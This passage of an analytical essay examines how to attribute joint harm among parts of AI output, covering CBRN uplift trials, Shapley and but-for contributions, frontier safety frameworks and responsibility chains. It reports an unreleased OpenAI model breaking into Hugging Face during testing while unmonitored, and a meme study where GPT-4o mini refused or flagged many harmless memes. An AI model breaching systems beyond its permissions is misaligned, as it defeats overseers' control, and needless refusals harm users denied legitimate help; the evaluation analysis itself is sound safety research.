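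A developer who only wants to know what blocking each part would achieve can leave out the group with neither part. Three groups of 128 people would be enough to detect both but-for contributions. Detecting standalone contributions requires far more people because the effects are so small. This is a problem in cases of joint harm, where evaluators want to show that each part is benign by itself. A trial with 100 people per group would probably find no significant effect of the steps alone, but it couldn't rule out an effect of several points.

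### A trial that varied the parts separately

One search of a preprint repository found only one clear case of a trial that randomises parts of a model's output separately, and none that used a dangerous task. A wider search might find more. The clear case is an experiment on trust, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses in advance and varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. Each person saw all eight combinations.

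Believing a wrong answer is a mild harm, so the results for wrong answers can fill in a harm table:

| Shown with the wrong answer | People who gave the same wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 68.2% |
| Both | 76.9% |

Explanations alone increased the harm by 4.6 points, and sources alone reduced it by 10. The interaction is 76.9 − 82.8 − 68.2 + 78.2 = 4.1 points, which suggests that an explanation cancels some of the benefit of sources. But with 308 answers per combination, the margin of error is about ±9 points, and Kim and colleagues report no significant interaction between explanations and sources on this measure.

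They did find significant interactions in how people rated the responses. Explanations and sources each raised people's confidence and their opinion of the response, but the two together raised these ratings by less than the sum of their separate effects. The rating scale may explain part of this. When the answer was right, people rated how well the response justified it at 2.58 out of 7 with neither part, 5.52 with an explanation, 4.45 with sources and 5.99 with both. Adding the separate effects would put the rating with both at 7.39, above the scale's maximum. For confidence, adding the effects predicts a rating within the scale, 6.21, and the actual rating was 5.83.

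The clearest interaction in people's accuracy was between the explanation and the answer. Without sources, an explanation raised accuracy by 11 points when Theta's answer was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the answer was wrong. This resembles a code comment that helps next to one version of the code and misleads next to another. However, each answer had its own explanation, so no explanation appeared beside both a right and a wrong answer. Kaufman and colleagues' experiment on code assertions and comments has the same limitation.

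Other experiments vary whole systems. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigned 693 people to explanations from four differently trained generators. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) uses a factorial design, but its factors include the model and the prompting strategy that produced an explanation. Both studies can show which system works better, but not which part of its output people used.

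Kim and colleagues needed only 308 people because everyone saw every combination. This design works for quick questions on unrelated subjects, but it would work badly for origami, because someone who has folded the figure once with the diagram will find it easier to fold again without it.

### Helping from the start or revising a plan

Trials of dangerous tasks usually compare access to a model with no access, but Amazon's also varied when the model arrived. In July 2026, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, reported a study of 527 people with little relevant training. The participants wrote mock attack plans in one of four domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and experts rated the plans without knowing who had used the model. Nobody carried out any plan. Each domain had three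 groups of 35 to 49 people:

| Group | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Plan with web search | Revise the plan with the model |
| Control only | Plan with web search | – |
| Treatment only | Plan with the model | – |

The design gives two estimates. "Generative uplift" compares plans people wrote with the model from the start against all first-day plans people wrote without it. "Revisionist uplift" compares the crossover group's revised plans against their originals.

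Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material if at least one measure of plan quality showed both kinds of uplift, each statistically significant and at least 10% of the measure's scale. Only the radiological domain met this standard. But experts rated 19% to 69% of the model-assisted plans as expert-level or better, depending on the domain, so all four domains passed the study's 10% cutoff for that test.

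These findings are compatible because expert-level output shows uplift only if people couldn't have done about as well with web search. The other three results still don't prove there was no uplift. With about 45 people per group and a correction for testing many measures at once, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. A model that helped people only when they used it from the start would also fail the test, however much it helped them.

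In at least one domain, generative and revisionist uplift were both significant but had opposite signs, so the model improved plans at one stage and made them worse at the other. A trial that made only one of these comparisons would have been misleading. The radiological ratings show how much the timing of the model's use can matter. Technical experts put the average chance of successful delivery at 28% for plans that used the model from the start and 17% for revised plans. Experts in security and terrorist operations ranked them the other way, at 21% and 28%.

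As with the image and the caption, what the model adds depends on when the person starts using it. But the Shapley value requires both orders to end with the same output. In Amazon's study, the finished plans differed, because a model used from the start can shape everything the person writes afterwards. A single value for the person and model together can't describe both cases, so averaging the two kinds of uplift wouldn't give a Shapley value.

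Another weakness of the revisionist estimate is that some of the improvement could come from extra time. The crossover group had four more hours to work on its plans, and no group revised its plans without the model. Asking the control group to return for a second day of web search would have separated the effect of the extra time from the effect of the model. Extra time is a less convincing explanation where the revised plans were worse.

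After the study, Amazon added training data aimed at the weaknesses it had found and updated its content moderation system. When it repeated the tests, the modified model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Neither change required Amazon to divide the uplift among parts of the model's output, though knowing each part's contribution might have made the changes more precise. Gupta and colleagues gave high priority to only one recommendation, which was to investigate why and where the model had provided generative uplift in the radiological domain, develop a mitigation, and retest it.

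### Why uplift studies disagree

Earlier trials found anything from no measurable uplift to a large one. Gupta and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation asked 15 teams to plan biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues had ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory make bacteria produce a harmless protein. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer.

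| Study | Size | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Written plans | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 people | Laboratory work | First attempt succeeded for 1 of 5 without AI, 3 of 5 with it |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 people | Laboratory work | 6.6% succeeded without AI, 5.2% with it |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 people | Computer-based problems | About 5% correct without AI, over 17% with it |
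| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people | Written plans | Material uplift in one domain of four |

The RAND study is now mainly of historical interest, because it used models from the summer of 2023 and, with 15 teams, could have detected only a very large effect. The Los Alamos study is too small to interpret. A gap of one success against three among ten people would arise by chance about half the time. After a second attempt, the totals were three of five without AI and four of five with it. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference.

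The clearest contrast is between Hong's trial and Zhang's, because both gave novices leading models from about mid-2025. Hong's participants spent eight weeks in a laboratory, where they had to handle equipment and keep cells alive, while Zhang's worked on questions, data and code. Language models can answer questions directly, but they can't do physical lab work such as pipetting. Both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

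Hong's main measure of success also follows the AND pattern, because participants had to complete all three core laboratory tasks. Help with one task did not change the overall result if they failed another. More people with AI than without it succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, p = 0.059), but only four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed all three tasks.

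These numbers are too small to show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. By the formula above, detecting even a doubling from 6.6% would take about 318 people per group. After the trial, they pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. A modest benefit is more likely than none, but the trial can't establish it.

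Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, making it roughly three and a half times as high. The ten participants without a science or technology background alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern, so their use of AI on each task wasn't randomized.

AI helped on seven of Zhang's eight sets of problems. On the eighth, people without AI scored 0.58 and people with it scored 0.53, a difference that wasn't significant. The researchers had given participants the key scientific paper for this task, and they suspect this removed most of AI's advantage, since AI is good at finding the right paper. If so, the paper had the same effect as the free substitute caption, which almost eliminated the original caption's contribution. The comparison doesn't test this explanation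 well, because the researchers didn't randomise who got the paper and accidentally left part of the instructions out of the version for human participants.

In any two-group trial, uplift is the AI's but-for contribution, meaning the difference it makes to people who already have the existing tools. Uplift can shrink when those tools improve, even if the model stays the same. A factorial trial, which gives people a paper, the AI, both or neither, could test whether the AI's effect depends on the paper.

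Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the AI does without a person, which most uplift trials leave out. On a set of molecular biology problems, the best model scored 0.49 alone, while novices with access to several models scored 0.25. The novices may have overruled correct answers or asked the wrong questions. On a harder general test, the novices with AI did better than any model alone (0.28 against 0.21). If we count the person as a component, adding it lowered the score on the first test and raised it on the second. Uplift measured with an old model can therefore underestimate what a system makes possible once it can do the task by itself.

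Both trials are also out of date, because the models available in December 2026 are much stronger. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as an estimate of the worst-case risk.

### Control groups that use AI anyway

Keeping a control group away from AI is usually harder than keeping it away from a trial drug, because anyone with a phone can use a chatbot. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, describes two ways in which AI can reach a control group. Search engines now include AI-written answers, and participants can consult a chatbot at home after the day's session. Developers have sometimes limited control groups to "2023 level" online resources, but the web of 2023 is hard to recreate because much of it has changed.

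Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and on the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the control group later reported occasionally using AI to help them study. Excluding those four didn't change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues asked their control group to use a search page without AI summaries and logged the use of models on the study's own platform, but they couldn't rule out use elsewhere.

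A small leak can have a large effect on a factorial trial. Suppose that one in five people in each origami group not assigned both the steps and the diagram secretly gets both. The success rate in the group assigned neither rises from 5% to 8%, so the measured uplift falls from 15 points to 12. The success rate rises to 10.4% in the group assigned only the steps and 9.6% in the group assigned only the diagram, and the interaction falls from 10 points to 8. Detecting the total uplift now takes 128 people per group instead of 73, and detecting the interaction takes 508 instead of 272.

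Whether a control group should use AI depends on what the trial is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure what AI adds to web search, any use of AI in the control group is contamination. If it is meant to measure how much risk a new model adds beyond the models people already have (its marginal risk), the control group should use those models. Both trials are legitimate, but a reader can't compare their results without knowing which tools each control group had.

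The treatment can also change during a trial. Hong's participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 of the eight-week programme and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, and Zhang's gained Claude Opus 4 about halfway through data collection. This is realistic, because people do switch to new models, but it makes the trial harder to repeat and its result harder to attribute to a particular model. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials and documented emerging solutions, including shared libraries of standard tasks and evaluation tools with recorded versions. These would at least let researchers repeat the same task as models and baselines change.

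### Standards for reporting and sample size

STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for how developers should report tests of chemical and biological capabilities, but the criteria apply to benchmarks, which test a model without human participants. For uplift studies, STREAM offers only preliminary guidance, based on interviews with people who have run them. It advises evaluators to report how they chose the task, whom they recruited, what they did to prevent contamination, whether the model's safeguards were on, and what effects the study was large enough to detect.

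The more demanding May 2026 guidelines recommend that researchers specify and justify the control condition, track who actually used AI, and plan any study of interactions in advance. They also set a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about what AI causes, because a false result could mislead a young field. At that level, the origami trial would need 123 people per group to detect the total uplift and 461 per group, or 1,844 across the four groups, to detect the interaction. That is more than three times as many as Amazon recruited for all four of its domains.

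The guidelines also advise that testing an interaction takes about four times the sample needed for a main effect. This holds when the two effects are the same size. In the origami trial, a main effect of 10 points would need 68 people per group, and an interaction of 10 points would need 272. An interaction half as large as the main effect would need 16 times as many people as the main effect.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people and laboratories vary too much for formal tests of uplift to make sense, and that researchers should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. Their own observations show the value of such descriptions. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that used video and speech, volunteers found the extra channels distracting and mostly relied on the text. The model also kept telling them to press red buttons that didn't exist. A two-group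 trial would have combined these problems with the model's useful advice in a single success rate.

But description can't replace a large trial when a developer has to decide whether to release a model, as Amazon did. Observing ten people can suggest that text matters more than video, but it can't show how much risk would remain if the model stopped giving either one. A sensible approach would be to watch a small group first, then run the factorial trial on only the two components that seem to matter most.

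The trial would also need a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for measuring how AI increases people's ability to do harm, notes the serious ethical limits on realistic trials of malicious tasks and proposes ways to check how similar a substitute task is. For joint harm, the substitute should depend on its components in the same way as the dangerous task does. If written steps alone are enough for the harmless task but the dangerous one also requires a diagram, even a very large trial would give a wrong estimate of how the steps and the diagram interact in the dangerous task.

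## How each choice changes the safety verdict

Suppose a developer evaluates the image and caption that score 60 together and acts on any component that contributes at least 20 points. Acting could mean filtering the component, retraining the model that made it, or withholding that model. This rule can flag only the image, only the caption, both, or neither, depending on how the developer measures contributions.

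| Measure | What replaces a missing caption | Image | Caption | What the rule flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone contribution | Blank | 3 | 8 | Neither |
| But-for contribution | Blank | 50 | 55 | Both |
| Shapley value | Blank | 26.5 | 31.5 | Both |
| Shapley value, 80% weight on the caption | Blank | 12.4 | 45.6 | Caption |
| Standalone contribution | Free substitute | 46 | 1 | Image |
| But-for contribution | Free substitute | 50 | 5 | Image |
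| Shapley value | Free substitute | 48 | 3 | Image |
| Harm of the pair | Blank | – | – | The pair (58) |
| Harm of the pair | Free substitute | – | – | The pair (51) |

But-for contributions and unweighted Shapley values lead to the same verdicts here only because the threshold is low. At a threshold of 30 with a blank baseline, Shapley values would flag only the caption, while but-for contributions would still flag both parts.

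Testing the pair gives the most stable result, because changing the baseline lowers it only from 58 to 51. Applying the rule to the interaction would be less reliable, since the same change lowers it from 47 to 4. But a developer can't tell from a flag on the pair which part to change.

### Shares that shrink below the threshold

If a harm of 60 requires four parts, such as four pictures that tell a harmful story only as a set, each part's Shapley value is 15 and the rule flags none of them. If the same harm required three parts, each would get exactly 20 and the rule would flag them all.

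When a harm of severity H requires all n parts and is split equally among them, each part's share is H/n, which reaches a threshold t only if n is at most H/t. If severity is capped at 100, a threshold of 20 can never flag a harm that requires six or more parts.

The original image and caption can go unflagged in the same way. If the developer counts the caption's two sentences as separate parts, the Shapley values become 18.7 for the image and 19.7 for each sentence. All three are just below the threshold of 20, so the developer now flags nothing in the same post where it previously flagged every part.

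Flagging any part with at least an equal share of the total could prevent dilution, but it would flag something even in a post with only 1 point of harm, because some part always has at least that share. But-for contributions avoid dilution when every part is necessary, because each of the four pictures then contributes 60. They fail when any one part is enough to cause the harm, as with four copies of the same slogan. Testing the whole output first catches both cases, and the developer can then look for the part to change.

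Dilution can also happen over time. In the earlier example of eleven captioning tools, no release would reach the threshold of 20 when compared with the one before, because each added only 5 points. If releases were instead compared with the starting harm of 5, the fourth would reach the threshold.

### Moderating a post

A platform deciding whether to leave a post up needs to know how harmful the whole post is. If it decides to act, it also needs to know which part to delete to reduce the harm. A system that judges each part separately can get both decisions wrong.

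Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, tried to identify which part of a meme makes a model refuse to discuss it. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to classify 500 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset. Of the 487 memes they processed successfully, the model refused to answer for 144, or 30%. They then sent the images from those 144 memes without the text. They attributed the original refusal to the image for the 72 memes the model refused again, and to the text for the 72 it accepted.

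They conclude that separate filters for images and text block memes before the model can consider the combination. The even split is weak evidence for this, because they never sent the text alone. Four patterns are possible:

| Image alone | Text alone (not tested) | Both | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | Refused | Refused | Either part is enough |
| Refused | Accepted | Refused | The image |
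| Accepted | Refused | Refused | The text |
| Accepted | Accepted | Refused | The combination |

The image test can't separate the last two rows, so anywhere from none to all 72 of the "text" refusals could have come from the combination. In effect, Selvanayagam and Kurti measured the text's but-for contribution to the refusals and assigned the rest to the image, so the two counts had to add up to 144 whether or not the text and image interacted.

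In one of Selvanayagam and Kurti's examples, the combination of text and image seems more likely to have triggered the refusal than the text alone. The meme pairs the words "indians evolution after 15august1947" with a diagram of evolution. The words contain no slur, but a model could easily read the diagram as turning them into an insult. Selvanayagam and Kurti suggest that sensitive keywords triggered the refusal. The dataset labels the meme as not hateful.

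The test also changed the prompt as well as the text. The original prompt was to look for hate, while the second was only to analyse the image, so the new prompt may explain some of the acceptances. The image files in Hateful Memes also have the captions printed on them, and the paper doesn't mention erasing them. If the captions were still visible, the "image-only" test still included the text.

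The model's mistakes would cause problems on a real platform. It flagged 113 of 125 hateful memes but also 104 of 362 harmless ones. The paper describes these counts as excluding refusals, but they add up to all 487 memes, so refusals were probably counted as "hateful" verdicts. If so, at least 31 of the 144 refusals were for harmless memes, because the model flagged only 113 hateful ones.

If one post in a hundred were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, then out of every 10,000 posts the model would flag about 90 hateful ones and 2,840 harmless ones. VLSU's results show a similar trade-off between catching unsafe pairs and over-blocking. GPT-4o mini is far behind current models, so these rates don't describe what a platform could achieve today.

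Moderators should decide whether to act based on the harm of the pair. They can then use but-for contributions with a blank baseline to see what each deletion would achieve. Using standalone contributions would leave the harmful pair online, and using Shapley values would make deleting one copy of a repeated slogan look helpful when it isn't.

A substitute baseline is usually wrong for a filter, but it becomes relevant if users replace a deleted caption with the free one. Deleting the original caption would then prevent only 5 points of harm, unless the platform also recognised the new pair.

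### Releasing a model

A release decision depends on how much harm the model would add, and that depends on which existing tools count as the baseline. Companies' safety frameworks use different baselines, sometimes within the same document.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) places a model at the "High" threshold for biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, a rival's newer model doesn't reduce the measured help. The cybersecurity thresholds describe what a model can do, without a dated baseline.

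The framework's baseline for safeguards can move. If a rival releases a model that reaches one of these thresholds without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

These rules could give two verdicts on the caption model. Compared with old tools, which leave the harm at 5, the model adds 55 points and crosses a threshold of 20. Once a rival offers the free substitute, removing the model's safeguards adds at most 5 points, which a company might not consider meaningful. The requirement to stay ahead of the rival prevents a complete race to the bottom, but the least careful developer still helps set the standard.

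Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework's wording is narrower. It allows OpenAI to adjust safeguards but doesn't promise a release, though the provision does cover models at the "Critical" threshold.

The framework also covers agents, not only isolated models. Evaluators test versions of the model that rarely refuse, with the best available supporting software. The framework requires a new assessment when a major feature or another change in how people can use a model makes the previous assessment unreliable. Adding image generation to a caption model could therefore require a new assessment, even if the caption model stayed the same. It is less clear how the framework would treat harm that appears only when users add another company's images.

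In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the Astra model "Critical" because, with the right tools and access, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. A test without the tools could have missed this, just as a test of the caption alone misses most of its harm. OpenAI didn't need to work out how much of the capability came from Astra and how much from its tools to decide that the model required stronger safeguards.

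Underestimating a component can also leave the whole system without a safeguard. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had underestimated what an unreleased model could do, so it wasn't monitoring the model when it broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which no longer fitted the systems it was building.

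In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with new laws in California and the European Union. According to this document, the older framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal thresholds for computing power. Readers therefore have to check which document a safety verdict refers to.

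Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The July 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development and the world could become less safe. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this hasn't happened yet.

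This argument relies on a current baseline, since it concerns what one company can achieve while its rivals continue. But the policy also uses a fixed baseline. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model could replace world-leading experts whom a team would otherwise need to recruit, and "otherwise" could mean in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The choice of fixed baseline can also change the verdict. Suppose, as an invented example, that a harm score is 5 with the tools of 2021 and 45 with those of 2023. A caption that raises the score to 60 contributes 55 against the older tools and 15 against the newer ones, so a threshold of 20 would flag it only against the older tools.

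Another of Anthropic's thresholds explicitly requires attribution. It depends on whether AI progress has doubled in speed and whether the automation of research, rather than causes such as more staff or computing power, plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase. These causes can reinforce each other. Suppose the normal speed is 1, extra computing power or automation alone raises it to 1.3, and the two together raise it to 2. Automation's standalone contribution is 30% of the increase, its Shapley value is 50%, and its but-for contribution is 70%. The but-for figure seems most useful if computing power will keep growing, because it measures the effect of automation when extra computing power is already present.

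Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes Anthropic's new Risk Reports as a place to disclose when its models pose an absolute risk but add little marginal risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports but notes that they depend largely on what the company says about itself. GovAI worries that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their commitments, but thinks honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep.

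The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines several thresholds by the additional expected harm that a model's help could cause. The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to set risk tiers based on model capabilities. It covers models rather than complete AI systems, but calls for developers to consider the software into which others may foreseeably integrate their models.

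| Framework | Main comparison | What it assesses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Tools available in 2021 | Models and agents, with supporting tools |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Stated capabilities, with no dated baseline | Models and agents, with supporting tools |
| OpenAI, relaxing safeguards | A rival's release | Safeguards on a deployed model |
| Anthropic, new weapons | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | AI systems |
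| Google DeepMind | Expected harm that the model adds | Models with supporting software |
| EU Code of Practice | Capability tiers | Models, considering the systems they may join |

OpenAI said both kinds of evidence contributed to its decision to release its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned version still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the "High" threshold. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capability but didn't substantially advance the frontier.

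The comparison with o3 supports a claim about gpt-oss's absolute capability, and the comparison with other open models supports a claim about its marginal risk. The marginal-risk claim would have been much weaker alone, because gpt-oss becomes part of the baseline for the next open model.

Before releasing a model, developers should test it with the tools and components people are likely to combine with it, and compare the result with a fixed baseline. They should also report its but-for contribution, meaning how much harm would be avoided by withholding the model, given current substitutes. Developers who test the model only on its own can miss a dangerous combination, and those who consider only marginal risk can approve releases that gradually increase harm. If they use Shapley values to divide the harm among components, each component's share can fall below a threshold even when withholding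 any one of them would prevent all the harm.

### Training the models that made the parts

Shares can also become rewards or penalties in training, as in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, which uses Shapley values to divide a team's score among several language models. It then divides each model's share among that model's messages:

message reward = φ × [1/k + λ(s − s̄)].

Here φ is the model's Shapley value and k is its number of messages. A judge labels each message s = 1 if it supports the model's overall contribution, 0 if it doesn't affect it, and −1 if it opposes it. The average label is s̄, and λ controls how much the labels matter. If a model has a Shapley value of 0.6 and three messages labelled 1, 0 and −1, and λ is 0.25, the messages receive 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05. If a harmful model has a negative Shapley value, its supporting messages receive the largest penalty.

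When the team fails completely, a judge looks for the first message that takes the work off track, and training contrasts this message with a better one. The paper argues that because the total is zero in these cases, Shapley shares would offer little guidance and might penalise attempts to repair an error.

Shapley shares can be informative even when they sum to zero. Suppose a writer succeeds with a neutral stand-in for its checker, but the real checker ruins the result. If the checker also fails without the writer, the writer's share is 0.5 and the checker's is −0.5, which correctly identifies the checker as the problem. The shares are uninformative when every combination fails, because they are all zero.

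Assigning blame by finding the first error is a problem for joint harm because the verdict depends on the order in which the parts were added. If one model draws a harmless rooftop picture and another then adds the caption, the output becomes dangerous only when the caption appears, so the method would blame the caption model. If the caption came first, it would blame the image model. Blaming the last model can make sense if it saw both parts and could have avoided the combination, but it would teach the wrong lesson to a caption model that never saw the picture.

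*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* is a theoretical proposal without experiments, so it doesn't measure how often such mistakes would occur. An invented example shows how Shapley rewards could favour the wrong image. The caption is the same as before, but the image model can choose between the rooftop picture and a graphic news photograph. The caption makes the news photograph less harmful by explaining its context.

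| Image | Harm alone | Harm with caption | Image's but-for contribution | Image's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooftop picture | 5 | 60 | 50 | 26.5 |
| News photograph | 40 | 30 | 20 | 29 |

The news photograph would halve the harm of the finished post. But an image model trained to minimise its Shapley value would produce the rooftop picture, because that value gives half its weight to the harm the image does without the caption. A penalty based on the but-for contribution would lead the model to produce the news photograph instead.

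If the caption stays fixed, minimising the image's but-for contribution is the same as minimising the harm of the pair. But-for penalties therefore suit training one model at a time, even though they don't add up to the total harm. The blank-caption case matters only if people will use the image without the caption. When both models can change, the developer should test the new combinations, because a change to the image that reduces harm with the old caption may not reduce it with a new one.

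### Dividing responsibility along a deployment chain

Accountability differs from training because several organisations may have to share responsibility for the same harm. Hu and colleagues' formula makes a party's responsibility proportional to its but-for contribution when the harm was foreseeable, and they describe how this might work for an agent that browses the web.

In Hu and colleagues' example, a monitor sorts an agent's partial runs into states and estimates how likely runs in each state are to fail. The agent enters an unsuitable search query, which puts the run in a state with a failure risk of 0.51, and later goes to an outside search engine, where the risk is 0.434. Hu and colleagues link the query to the developer of a search skill, who didn't specify what the skill should retrieve. They link the outside search to the platform operator, who didn't restrict where the agent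 could go. The agent's developer bears some responsibility for not testing the combination, and institutions bear the rest.

The risk estimates can't serve directly as causal contributions. A run that enters the unsuitable-query state might have failed with a better query too, perhaps because the task was hard. To find the query's but-for contribution, an evaluator would need to replace the query and rerun the task. Hu and colleagues recognise that their measure isn't directly observable and suggest estimating it from execution records, reruns and controlled removals. In their example, they identify responsible parties but don't calculate numerical shares.

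Hu and colleagues also let a party's level of responsibility vary across headings such as standards and regulation, then use weights to combine the levels into one share. Suppose a skill developer scores 0.6 for standards and 0.1 for regulation, while a platform operator scores 0.2 and 0.7. With equal weights, their shares are 0.35 and 0.45. If standards count for 80%, the shares become 0.50 and 0.30. Changing the weights moves the larger share from the operator to the developer, although neither did anything differently.

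This flexibility conflicts with the rule that responsibility is proportional to causal contribution. If both parties could foresee the harm and their contributions stay fixed, the ratio between their shares must stay fixed too. Changing the weights would break the rule unless the scores also changed. Recording the weights before an incident, as Hu and colleagues propose, would at least prevent the parties from choosing them after seeing who benefits.

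They also want developers to test every combination of components that might be active together. With 20 independent skills, that could mean more than a million combinations. A practical system would have to limit which skills can run together or focus testing on the most dangerous combinations. Someone would still have to take responsibility for the untested ones.

Shapley values are a reasonable starting point for dividing a fixed bill. They can be weighted for fault or foreseeability if the people setting the weights explain why. Standalone contributions would leave most joint harm unassigned, and but-for contributions can add up to more than the bill or to zero.

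A minimum share for liability would bring back the dilution problem. If four companies supply parts that are all necessary for a harm of 60, an equal split gives each a share of 15, and a law that exempts shares below 20 would hold none of them liable. The law could instead apply the threshold to the total harm and then divide liability among the companies, so that those with small shares would pay less but would not be exempt.
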